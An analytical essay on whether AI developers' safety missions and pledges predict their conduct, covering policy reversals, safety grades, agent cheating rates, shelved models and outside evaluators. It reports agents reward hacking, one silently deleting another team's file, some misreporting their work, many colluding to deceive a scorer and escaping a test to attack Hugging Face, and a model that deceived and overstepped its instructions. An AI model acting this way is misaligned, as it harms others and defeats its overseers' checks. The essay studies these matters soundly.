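In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out safety measures for increasingly dangerous AI systems. The company promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind the models' abilities. The promise was more specific than a mission statement, and keeping it would have hurt the company commercially, since a pause would let competitors overtake it.

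Anthropic has revised the policy several times. In October 2024 it gave itself more flexibility in how it assessed models. In May 2025, shortly before releasing a model that required stronger security, it narrowed the security standard to exclude theft by the most sophisticated insiders. Version 3.0, in February 2026, dropped the promise to pause unilaterally.

Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company also said that measuring whether a model had become dangerous had proved harder than expected. In the new policy, it separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and added regular public risk reports,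 some of which outsiders would review. It said it would still consider delaying if it was leading the race and saw a significant risk of catastrophe.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally as they approached certain danger levels. Some now make their precautions depend on what competitors do. OpenAI, for example, said in 2025 that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

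The racing model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, in which a careful team that slows down can lose to a careless one, gives Anthropic's argument some support. But they published that model in 2013, and Anthropic already had competitors when it made its promise ten years later. Perhaps it expected rivals or governments to follow its example and learned that they would not. Or perhaps the promise was easy to make while its models were far from the danger levels. These explanations have different implications for the company's sincerity, and an outsider cannot tell from the policy alone which is right.

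For predicting behaviour, the outcome matters more than the explanation, and a reader who relied on the 2023 promise would have been wrong about 2026. DuPont's conditional promise in 1975 to stop making CFCs is a close parallel. DuPont kept the wording and disputed whether the condition had been met, while Anthropic openly changed the wording. Anthropic's approach is easier for outsiders to check, but in both cases the company that made the promise also judged when it applied.

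Conditional pledges can still be useful. If each developer sincerely promises to stop when the others do, they could all stop together without any of them falling behind. They would need a way to confirm that the others had stopped, and someone to organise the first step. The institute credits OpenAI with calling for global institutions that could slow development when necessary. Until such bodies exist, all four developers could keep their promises without any of them stopping.

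Google and Meta, which are ordinary companies, retreated from their pause pledges, and so did the two companies with public benefit structures. Four companies provide only weak evidence about the effect of legal form, but the pattern fits Lévesque's conclusion.

### Military work

In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and published AI principles that listed uses it would not pursue, including weapons and any surveillance that broke international norms. It removed the list in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and his colleague James Manyika said that countries were now competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead.

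Google kept its mission to benefit humanity when it removed its list of AI uses it would not pursue, because people can sincerely hold that mission and still disagree about weapons. Someone who thinks AI weapons will make war more likely would want Google to refuse the work, while someone who thinks a democracy needs them to deter an invasion would want Google to accept it. Outsiders could learn something from the list, and from its removal, that they could not learn from the mission.

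The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, like Google, had reversed earlier bans on military uses between 2024 and 2026. Its reviewers treated the shift as a growing source of harm, but that judgment depends partly on one's view of the wars and governments involved.

In February 2026 the US Defense Department demanded that Anthropic drop two limits on the use of Claude, one on mass surveillance of Americans and one on weapons that act without human control. Anthropic refused, and the government ordered its agencies to stop using Claude. Within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department, which it said included similar limits. Anthropic's refusal counts against the strongest form of Lévesque's claim, since it put at risk a contract worth up to $200 million and the company's other government business. The commercial cost is hard to judge, though, because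 the dispute also brought Anthropic many new users.

The limits also left much military use open. The *Washington Post* reported a link between Claude and an American strike that killed around 120 girls at a school in Minab, Iran, on the first day of the war there. *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Bloomberg he did not know how the military had used the system. He added that such a use "doesn't even violate our red lines", because a human had made the final decision. A company can therefore stay within its stated limits without knowing whether its product contributed to a disaster.

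### Scoring companies on their promises

Examples like these are easy to pick to suit an argument, so it helps to score many companies by the same rules. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* does this for pledges made from 2023 onward, splitting eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the company had outsiders test its models for dangerous behaviour. A company got a point only if its own public documents showed that it had kept its promise, based on evidence up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53%.

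Companies scored lowest on securing model weights, which a thief could use to run a copy of the model. The average score was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. Some may have had good security but not disclosed it, since describing defences can help an attacker. Others hardly develop models of their own, so the commitment did not fit them well. The researchers acknowledge both problems. They add that the White House set up no system for checking what companies did, and that many of the commitments were too vague to tell when a company had met them.

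All the companies in the study had signed the commitments, so an observer could not have predicted from the signatures alone that OpenAI would score 83% and Apple 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, a safety association set up by leading developers, did take the top six places. But they were also among the largest and most closely watched companies in the field, so the association may have contributed little to their scores.

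Those scores are now out of date. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 measures of responsible conduct for the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index, using evidence up to 3 June. The measures include how companies test for danger, what they publish and who can stop a release.

*Overall grades, with scores on a scale from 0 to 4.3*

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Score, July 2026 | Answered the institute's survey |
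|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | D | D− | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | No |

The three companies with nearly identical missions hold the top three places, so a declared aim of benefiting humanity goes with better grades here, but the reason is unclear. These companies are also rich, well staffed and under heavy scrutiny in the United States and Britain. DeepMind and Anthropic also attracted many researchers who already worried about AI risk, perhaps partly because of their missions. As with the White House pledges, self-selection could make a mission a useful clue even if the words changed nobody's conduct.

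The grades deserve some caution. The five companies that answered the institute's survey averaged 1.83, and the four that did not averaged 0.58. Not answering may be a sign of carelessness, but answering also gives graders more good practices to find. Ratings of companies' social responsibility had the same weakness, since they partly rewarded disclosure. The French developer Mistral objected that the method penalises companies that publish their models' weights, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Mistral argued that its customers can add the controls they need, and that outside scrutiny of open models is a safeguard.

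The institute also advocates strong action against catastrophic AI risk, and several of its graders share that concern. Graders who thought the danger exaggerated would probably have given higher grades for "existential safety", the category for plans to keep control of extremely capable AI, in which no company got more than a D+. The graders' views probably affected the grades more than the ranking, because the same experts judged every company.

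The Future of Life Institute's more specific criticisms are easier to check. At OpenAI, leaders can override the company's safety advisory group. At Google DeepMind, it is unclear which internal body could halt a release that executives want. Meta has a reasonable whistleblower policy but has enforced an agreement that stops a former employee from criticising it. At xAI, the reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team, and no procedure linking dangerous test results to release decisions. The institute concluded that at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, stated commitments were "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice".

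### How often the systems cheat

Good safety practice should eventually produce systems that behave better. One way to check is to give AI agents, which carry out computer tasks on their own, a chance to cheat. An agent can sometimes get a high score through *reward hacking*, which means exploiting a flaw in how people measure success instead of doing the job. Outside tests, an agent that takes forbidden shortcuts may damage other people's work.

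Gray Swan, an American AI security company, published comparative results in December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a large file another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes this example and gives several of the rates below.

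*Share of runs in which the agent cheated, for selected models*

| Developer | Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| xAI | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
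| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Small differences in the table may be due to chance. The plausible range for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so it could be nearly as good as OpenAI's best model or about as bad as Gemini 4 Neon. The large differences are unlikely to be due to chance and need an explanation.

The companies' missions do not explain the differences in how often their models cheat. Cheating rates for models from the three companies that promise to benefit humanity range from 0.8% to 62.8%, and the rate for xAI's Grok falls inside that range. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated nearly eight times as often as Gemini 4 Neon, although Google built both under the same mission. Flash is from an older generation and from Google's line of faster, cheaper models, so its age, size or training could account for the gap.

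Anthropic's models also differ from each other. Claude Opus 5 cheated more than three times as often as its successor, Opus 5.5. Before releasing either model, Anthropic had weakened its commitments by dropping its promise to pause, yet the newer model behaved better on this measure.

The improvement is less surprising because developers learn about this kind of fault quickly. Tests reveal cheating within hours, customers dislike it, and the developer can retrain the model before release. Nobody has comparable feedback on whether a company would really stop training a dangerous system.

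Companies' grades for safety practice match their models' cheating rates somewhat better than their missions do. Anthropic and OpenAI have the two highest grades in the index and the lowest cheating rates, while xAI has a failing grade and a very high rate. Google DeepMind is an exception, with the third-best grade but the worst model in the test. Four companies are too few to establish a link, and the newest models came out months after the index's evidence cutoff.

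Gray Swan's independence also matters because OpenAI ranks first in its test. Gray Swan funds its public tests itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. One of its founders, Zico Kolter, joined OpenAI's board in 2024 and has chaired the safety committee that can halt the company's releases. These ties are not evidence that the results are wrong, and Gray Swan publishes its data for each model, but they are a good reason for another organisation to repeat the test.

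The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found less reassuring results in related work. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of AISI's tests of what models can do. All five models AISI examined on cybersecurity tasks tried to cheat, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, and all five came from OpenAI or Anthropic. These results do not contradict Gray Swan's, because AISI tested earlier models than the ones at the top of Gray Swan's table and used different tasks.

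A low rate in a test may also overstate how well a model will behave in ordinary use, because a model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested.

Models' safety rankings can change depending on which danger researchers measure. Another Gray Swan test measures whether outsiders can take over an agent by hiding instructions in the material it reads. Google's newest models were among the strongest at resisting this, although they had cheated more than OpenAI's and Anthropic's. But attackers got past Gemini 4 Neon's safeguards against chemical weapons in 5.7% of single attempts, compared with 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

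Cheating rates measure one kind of accident, and tests of safeguards cover some kinds of misuse. Neither covers side effects, such as lost jobs or users who come to depend on a chatbot, which can occur even when a model follows every instruction. The tests also don't cover what a military customer does with a model that works properly.

They can also miss failures that arise when many agents work together. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been isolated during a cybersecurity test exchanged more than 70,000 messages, looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. Some got out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. GPT-6.2 Astra, which has the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's table, came out four months later. Its score suggests that OpenAI had made progress on the problem, but each scenario in that table tests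 one agent on an ordinary task, so the score is weak evidence of how a thousand agents would behave together.

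## How much should a mission statement change an estimate of AI risk?

Outsiders have to infer how careful an AI company is from what it says or does, and then infer from that whether its technology will be safe. A mission statement is little evidence of care if careless companies make the same statement. Even knowing that a company is careful would do little to help outsiders predict safety if careful companies build dangerous systems too.

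### From a statement to a risk estimate

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are 100 careful AI developers and 100 careless ones. An observer who knows nothing about a particular developer gives it a 50% chance of being careful. Of the careful developers, 95 state a safety mission, and so do 90 of the careless ones. Of the 185 developers that state a mission, then, 95 are careful, or about 51%. Learning that a developer states a safety mission therefore raises the observer's estimate by about one percentage point.

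Suppose the observer learns instead that a developer finished a model and then shelved it because of its safety tests. If 30 of the careful developers would do this but only five of the careless ones, then 30 of the 35 developers that shelve a model are careful, and the observer's belief that this developer is careful rises to 86%. The likelihood ratio is 6 for shelving the model, compared with 1.06 for the mission statement.

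Suppose careful developers' systems prove safe 80% of the time and careless developers' systems 60%. If half of developers are careful, the chance that a developer's technology is safe is 70% before considering the developer's mission statement.

- After the statement, it is 0.514 × 80% + 0.486 × 60% = 70.3%.
- After the shelving, it is 0.857 × 80% + 0.143 × 60% = 77.1%.

The statement raises the estimated chance of a safe outcome by about a quarter of a percentage point, and the act raises it by about seven points. No evidence of carefulness could raise it by more than ten points, because even a developer known to be careful has only an 80% chance of building something safe.

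The table below changes one assumption at a time.

*Chance that a developer's technology is safe, under invented assumptions*

| What changes | Before any evidence | After the statement | After the shelving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70% | 70.3% | 77.1% |
| Only 50% of careless developers state a safety mission | 70% | 73.1% | 77.1% |
| 15% of careless developers shelve a model, not 5% | 70% | 70.3% | 73.3% |
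| The observer starts with a 20% belief in carefulness | 64% | 64.2% | 72.0% |
| Systems prove safe 72% (careful) and 68% (careless) of the time | 70% | 70.1% | 71.4% |
| Systems prove safe 30% (careful) and 10% (careless) of the time | 20% | 20.3% | 27.1% |

The success rates in the last two rows matter most, but nobody has measured them for advanced AI. If careful and careless developers succeed almost equally often, even a costly act hardly changes the estimate. If both usually fail, the act adds seven points, but the technology will probably still be unsafe.

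How much an act reveals about a developer depends mainly on how often careless developers would do the same. If 15% of them would do it rather than 5%, the act changes the safety estimate by less than half as much. When a company does something that looks responsible, an outsider should therefore ask how much a company that didn't care would have had to give up to do the same.

Observers should also be slow to condemn a developer that has never shelved a model. In the example, 70 of the 100 careful developers have never shelved one, perhaps because their models passed. Learning that a developer has never shelved a model lowers the probability that it is careful only from 50% to 42%.

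### The model OpenAI did not release

In September 2026 OpenAI did what the developer in the example did and shelved a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, that it had planned to release in October. On 28 September, after the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the release was off, the company confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond its instructions without checking back.

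OpenAI may have found a serious fault and given up revenue to avoid harm. The decision also fitted its recent conduct. In August, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's comparison, as one would expect if the company had used the time to fix the problem.

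But a company interested only in money might have made the same choice. OpenAI already had plenty of new products to sell. Gangwar (2026) points out in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that it had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before. It was also short of computing power. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. Customers don't want an agent that lies to them, and a second public incident so soon after the first might have brought lawsuits or new laws. Senator Bernie Sanders was already threatening action in August, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms*.

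Each of these reasons makes it more likely that a careless company in OpenAI's position would also have shelved the model. If 15% of careless companies would have done so, the likelihood ratio falls from 6 to 2, and a 50% probability that OpenAI is careful rises to 67%, still a far larger increase than the mission statement produced.

The August pause adds less evidence than OpenAI's first decision, because both followed the Hugging Face attack and the public alarm about it. A careless company frightened into the first decision would probably have made the second as well. Two independent acts with a ratio of 2 each would have a combined ratio of 4, so the combined ratio for these two decisions should be lower.

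The shelving also showed that one of the world's leading developers had tried to build a well-behaved model and had finished one that deceived people. This is a reason to think that even careful developers fail more often than the observer had assumed. Suppose the news lowers both success rates by ten points, to 70% and 50%. Even if the shelving makes the observer 86% confident that the developer is careful, the chance of safety is then 67%, below the 70% the observer started with. Someone could therefore reasonably trust OpenAI more after its announcement and also worry more about AI.

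### Evaluators inside the companies

Also in September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading AI company give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. He committed Anthropic to doing so whether or not others did, and compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Sam Altman soon promised the same for OpenAI.

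In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started with METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that six METR staff work at Anthropic and that the company cannot veto their conclusions. Anthropic says it cannot publish everything itself because some of the information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious people.

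Inviting METR was a risk, because it had already criticised Anthropic in public. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on AI speeding up AI research, and found that this part did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey that METR considered too small and poorly framed to show much about the overall risk.

The arrangement's limits became clear in November. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing information that could accelerate other developers.

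This explanation is plausible, since helping competitors go faster could make a race more dangerous, but the same secrets are also worth a great deal of money. A careful company and a greedy one would black out many of the same lines, so readers can learn little from the redactions about which kind Anthropic is. The redactions also prevent readers from checking METR's reasoning. METR's right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material is valuable because readers at least know that evidence is missing.

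Comparing public and private documents can be more revealing. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it added that the overall speed-up could plausibly exceed 2, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. Anthropic's public wording was arguably accurate, since its central estimate was just under 2 and it thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher. But most readers would have pictured a speed-up well short of a doubling, and without an outside evaluator they would not have learned how close the estimate was to 2.

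In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) says flatly that it is not. Some METR staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, METR shares a building with some of those employees, and Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time. An accountant with such ties might have to give up the audit. These are good reasons not to treat METR as a regulator. Still, METR has published findings that Anthropic would probably have preferred to avoid, and the public would notice if Anthropic ended the arrangement.

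OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Critics quickly objected that this was much less than Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the four could read the company's internal messages and that only two seemed free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. At BP's Texas City refinery, consultants learned by talking to workers how many of them feared a catastrophe, so access to staff could matter as much as access to models.

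Two of the assessors have published their terms. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of unpaid work on how well OpenAI's tests detect behaviour such as deception, and notes that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine human control.

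*Terms of three arrangements for outside evaluators*

| Evaluator and company | Length | Limits on publication | What the evaluator can still disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Ongoing, as pledged | Anthropic can require redactions | Whether its findings depended on redacted evidence |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Four months | OpenAI can request redactions, and has to confirm what employees said unless Apollo can establish it independently | How redactions or a refusal to confirm limit its conclusions |
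| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can publish nothing about models used only inside the company | Which requests for access OpenAI refused |

The last restriction is a large one, because it prevents Transluce from reporting publicly on a model shelved before release, although Transluce can give its full findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. A safeguard in Apollo's terms should help, since OpenAI may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Even so, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reports that researchers at Nightingale warned that the limits on Apollo's access could keep it from reaching a firm answer.

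The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that the programme did not meet Altman's pledge, but welcomed it because nobody was forcing OpenAI to let the assessors in (Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). That reason is only partly true, because both companies had signed a White House accord on advanced AI that included a promise to work with outside evaluators. Since every signatory made that promise, having some evaluators does little to distinguish careful companies from careless ones, and the terms of access are more informative.

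A company with something to hide could easily allow a short visit whose scope it controls, but open-ended access for people who can publish criticism would be riskier for it. Anthropic's arrangement is therefore the stronger signal of the two, despite the heavy redactions. OpenAI plans a broader assessment with Transluce in early 2027, which may narrow the gap if it happens.

### Statements that investors can sue over

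In 2026 Anthropic filed a registration statement, the document a company must give US regulators before it sells shares to the public. People who buy the shares can sue if the document is false or misleading about something important, without having to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Lying in a securities filing is therefore much riskier than lying on a website.

A company's legal risk from a misleading statement depends on how specific the statement is. American courts usually dismiss lawsuits over vague phrases such as "committed to safety" as puffery. In 2012, by contrast, BP agreed to pay $525 million to settle US charges that it had misled investors about how fast oil was leaking after the Deepwater Horizon explosion. Those charges were about a measurable quantity, and a similar case over BP's goal of causing "no harm to people" would probably have failed. A mission statement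 is therefore hardly better evidence in a filing than anywhere else.

Liability also deters false reassurance more than false alarm. Investors sue when a company hides a danger that later costs them money, but rarely when it lists one that never materialises. Lawyers therefore advise companies to include every risk they can think of. If an AI company warns in a filing that its systems might cause a catastrophe, this may show real concern, but a careless company would include the same warning on its lawyers' advice.

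In an amended filing of 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI that greatly speeds up AI research. It based this statement on the progress it expected rather than on what it had observed in its current models.

This can be read as a plain admission, made under legal risk, that invites scrutiny. According to NPR, METR's report on the same subject had just led some people to call for regulation. But investors in a fast-growing company like to hear that its research is accelerating, so the admission may have helped sell shares. Anthropic described what it expected to happen, which avoided conceding that its existing models had already passed the threshold.

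Anthropic was more direct in this filing than in August, when it stressed that the speed-up was below 2. The change could be due to the threat of lawsuits, to the estimate METR had published five days before the filing, or to developments in Anthropic's research since the summer.

Securities law is also limited as evidence about safety because it protects investors against losing money and gives no rights to anyone else an AI system might hurt. If a product harmed other people without affecting the share price, the company could disclose very little about the harm and still comply.

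### Is it better to have careful companies at the frontier?

Anthropic, which warns that AI could be catastrophic, explained why it builds AI anyway in *Core Views on AI Safety*, an essay it published in March 2023. It argued that AI might soon have enormous effects and that nobody knew how to make very capable systems reliably safe. It also argued that some dangers appear only in the most capable models, so researchers need access to these models to study them, and the models are expensive to build. If the problem turned out to be unsolvable, a company at the frontier could gather the evidence and warn others. In a document on Claude's values published in January 2026, Anthropic called its strategy a "calculated bet", reasoning that if powerful AI is coming anyway, safety-focused developers should be among those leading its development.

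Whether the bet succeeds depends on how much the careful company speeds up its rivals, and its founders could be entirely sincere either way. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that its presence raises the chance that a careful developer builds the first extremely powerful system from 30% to 50%. If careful developers succeed 80% of the time and others 60%, that adds four percentage points to the chance of safety. But if the added competition makes everyone cut corners and lowers both success rates by five points, the chance of safety ends up one point lower than if the company had never existed.

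Careful companies may also influence the others. Altman promised employee-level access for evaluators only after Amodei had done so, which suggests that one company can raise the standard for the rest. OpenAI then delivered something weaker, so the influence has limits. Anthropic's abandoned promise to pause had less effect on its rivals.

The writer Scott Alexander made a well-known case for scepticism in 2023, after OpenAI published a plan for handling extremely capable AI. He asked readers to imagine an oil company issuing a wonderful statement on climate change, saying it has listened to environmentalists and will do what they recommend once climate change becomes a real threat. An environmentalist might be pleased, but would also notice that the company is still drilling. Alexander thought OpenAI's statement was good, thanked the company for it and hoped it was telling the truth, so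 he was not accusing it of lying.

The comparison with oil companies is a good argument against relying on promises to be careful later, but it describes the danger less well. Burning a barrel of oil releases about the same amount of carbon however responsible the company that sold it, so in the two-step example the success rates for careful and careless oil companies would be nearly equal. A careful AI developer, however, might build a safer system than a careless one. People who think that nobody can control AI much more capable than humans would reply that the comparison still holds, because they think carefulness makes little difference to the outcome. Much of the disagreement about whether to trust AI companies is therefore about how hard the technical problem is.

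*Artificial Guarantees*, compiled by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, pairs statements by Anthropic and OpenAI with later conduct that seems to contradict them. In one pair, Anthropic says it will not work to advance the state of the art, then announces that a new model "raises the industry bar for intelligence". In another, Altman warns that AI going wrong could mean "lights out for all of us", then later describes more modest fears.

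Some of these pairs show a contradiction, but others are less convincing. Altman may have changed his mind. *Core Views* expressed a wish not to speed up AI progress, which is weaker than the promise ControlAI describes. The collection also criticises Anthropic for opposing parts of a proposed California safety law, but a company can support regulation while disliking a particular bill. After legislators amended that bill in 2024, Amodei wrote to the governor that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

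The collection shows that a sincere-sounding statement from these companies is no guarantee, and it shows which kinds of promise to watch. The clearest reversals came when keeping the promise would have meant letting a rival get ahead. Because the collection lists only failures, it can't show how often either company keeps its word.

### Which company is careful, and is the technology safe?

Supporters and critics of safety-minded companies are often answering different questions. Supporters argue that some developers are more careful than others, which is probably true, but the technology could still be too dangerous for anyone to build at the present pace, as critics argue. Similarly, a patient who must have an operation should choose the most careful surgeon in town, but that surgeon's carefulness is a poor reason to have an operation that kills most patients whoever performs it.

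The last row of the earlier table describes this situation. In that row, a developer that shelves a model is almost certainly a better choice than one picked at random, but its technology still has only a 27% chance of being safe. Someone deciding which company to work for or buy from mostly needs to compare companies, but a legislator deciding whether to allow a more powerful generation of AI needs the overall chance that it will be safe, which a ranking of companies can't provide.

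OpenAI's own leaders have recently argued that one company's care is not enough. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) promised that OpenAI would slow or stop when it could not make a system safe enough, but said that technical work inside individual laboratories would not be enough and asked for mandatory national rules. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, went further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November. They argued that even a perfectly aligned AI, one with the goals its makers intended, might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. They proposed that all leading developers accept limits on how far AI may surpass people, and loosen those limits only as safeguards improve.

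OpenAI would benefit from such limits in some ways. A shared ceiling would let it slow down without losing its position among the leading developers, and it has left open exactly where the first threshold would be and how a developer would pass it, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). But the argument about control does not depend on OpenAI's motives, so outsiders can judge it on its merits. If the argument is right, even a very careful developer could follow all its own rules and still build something it could not control.
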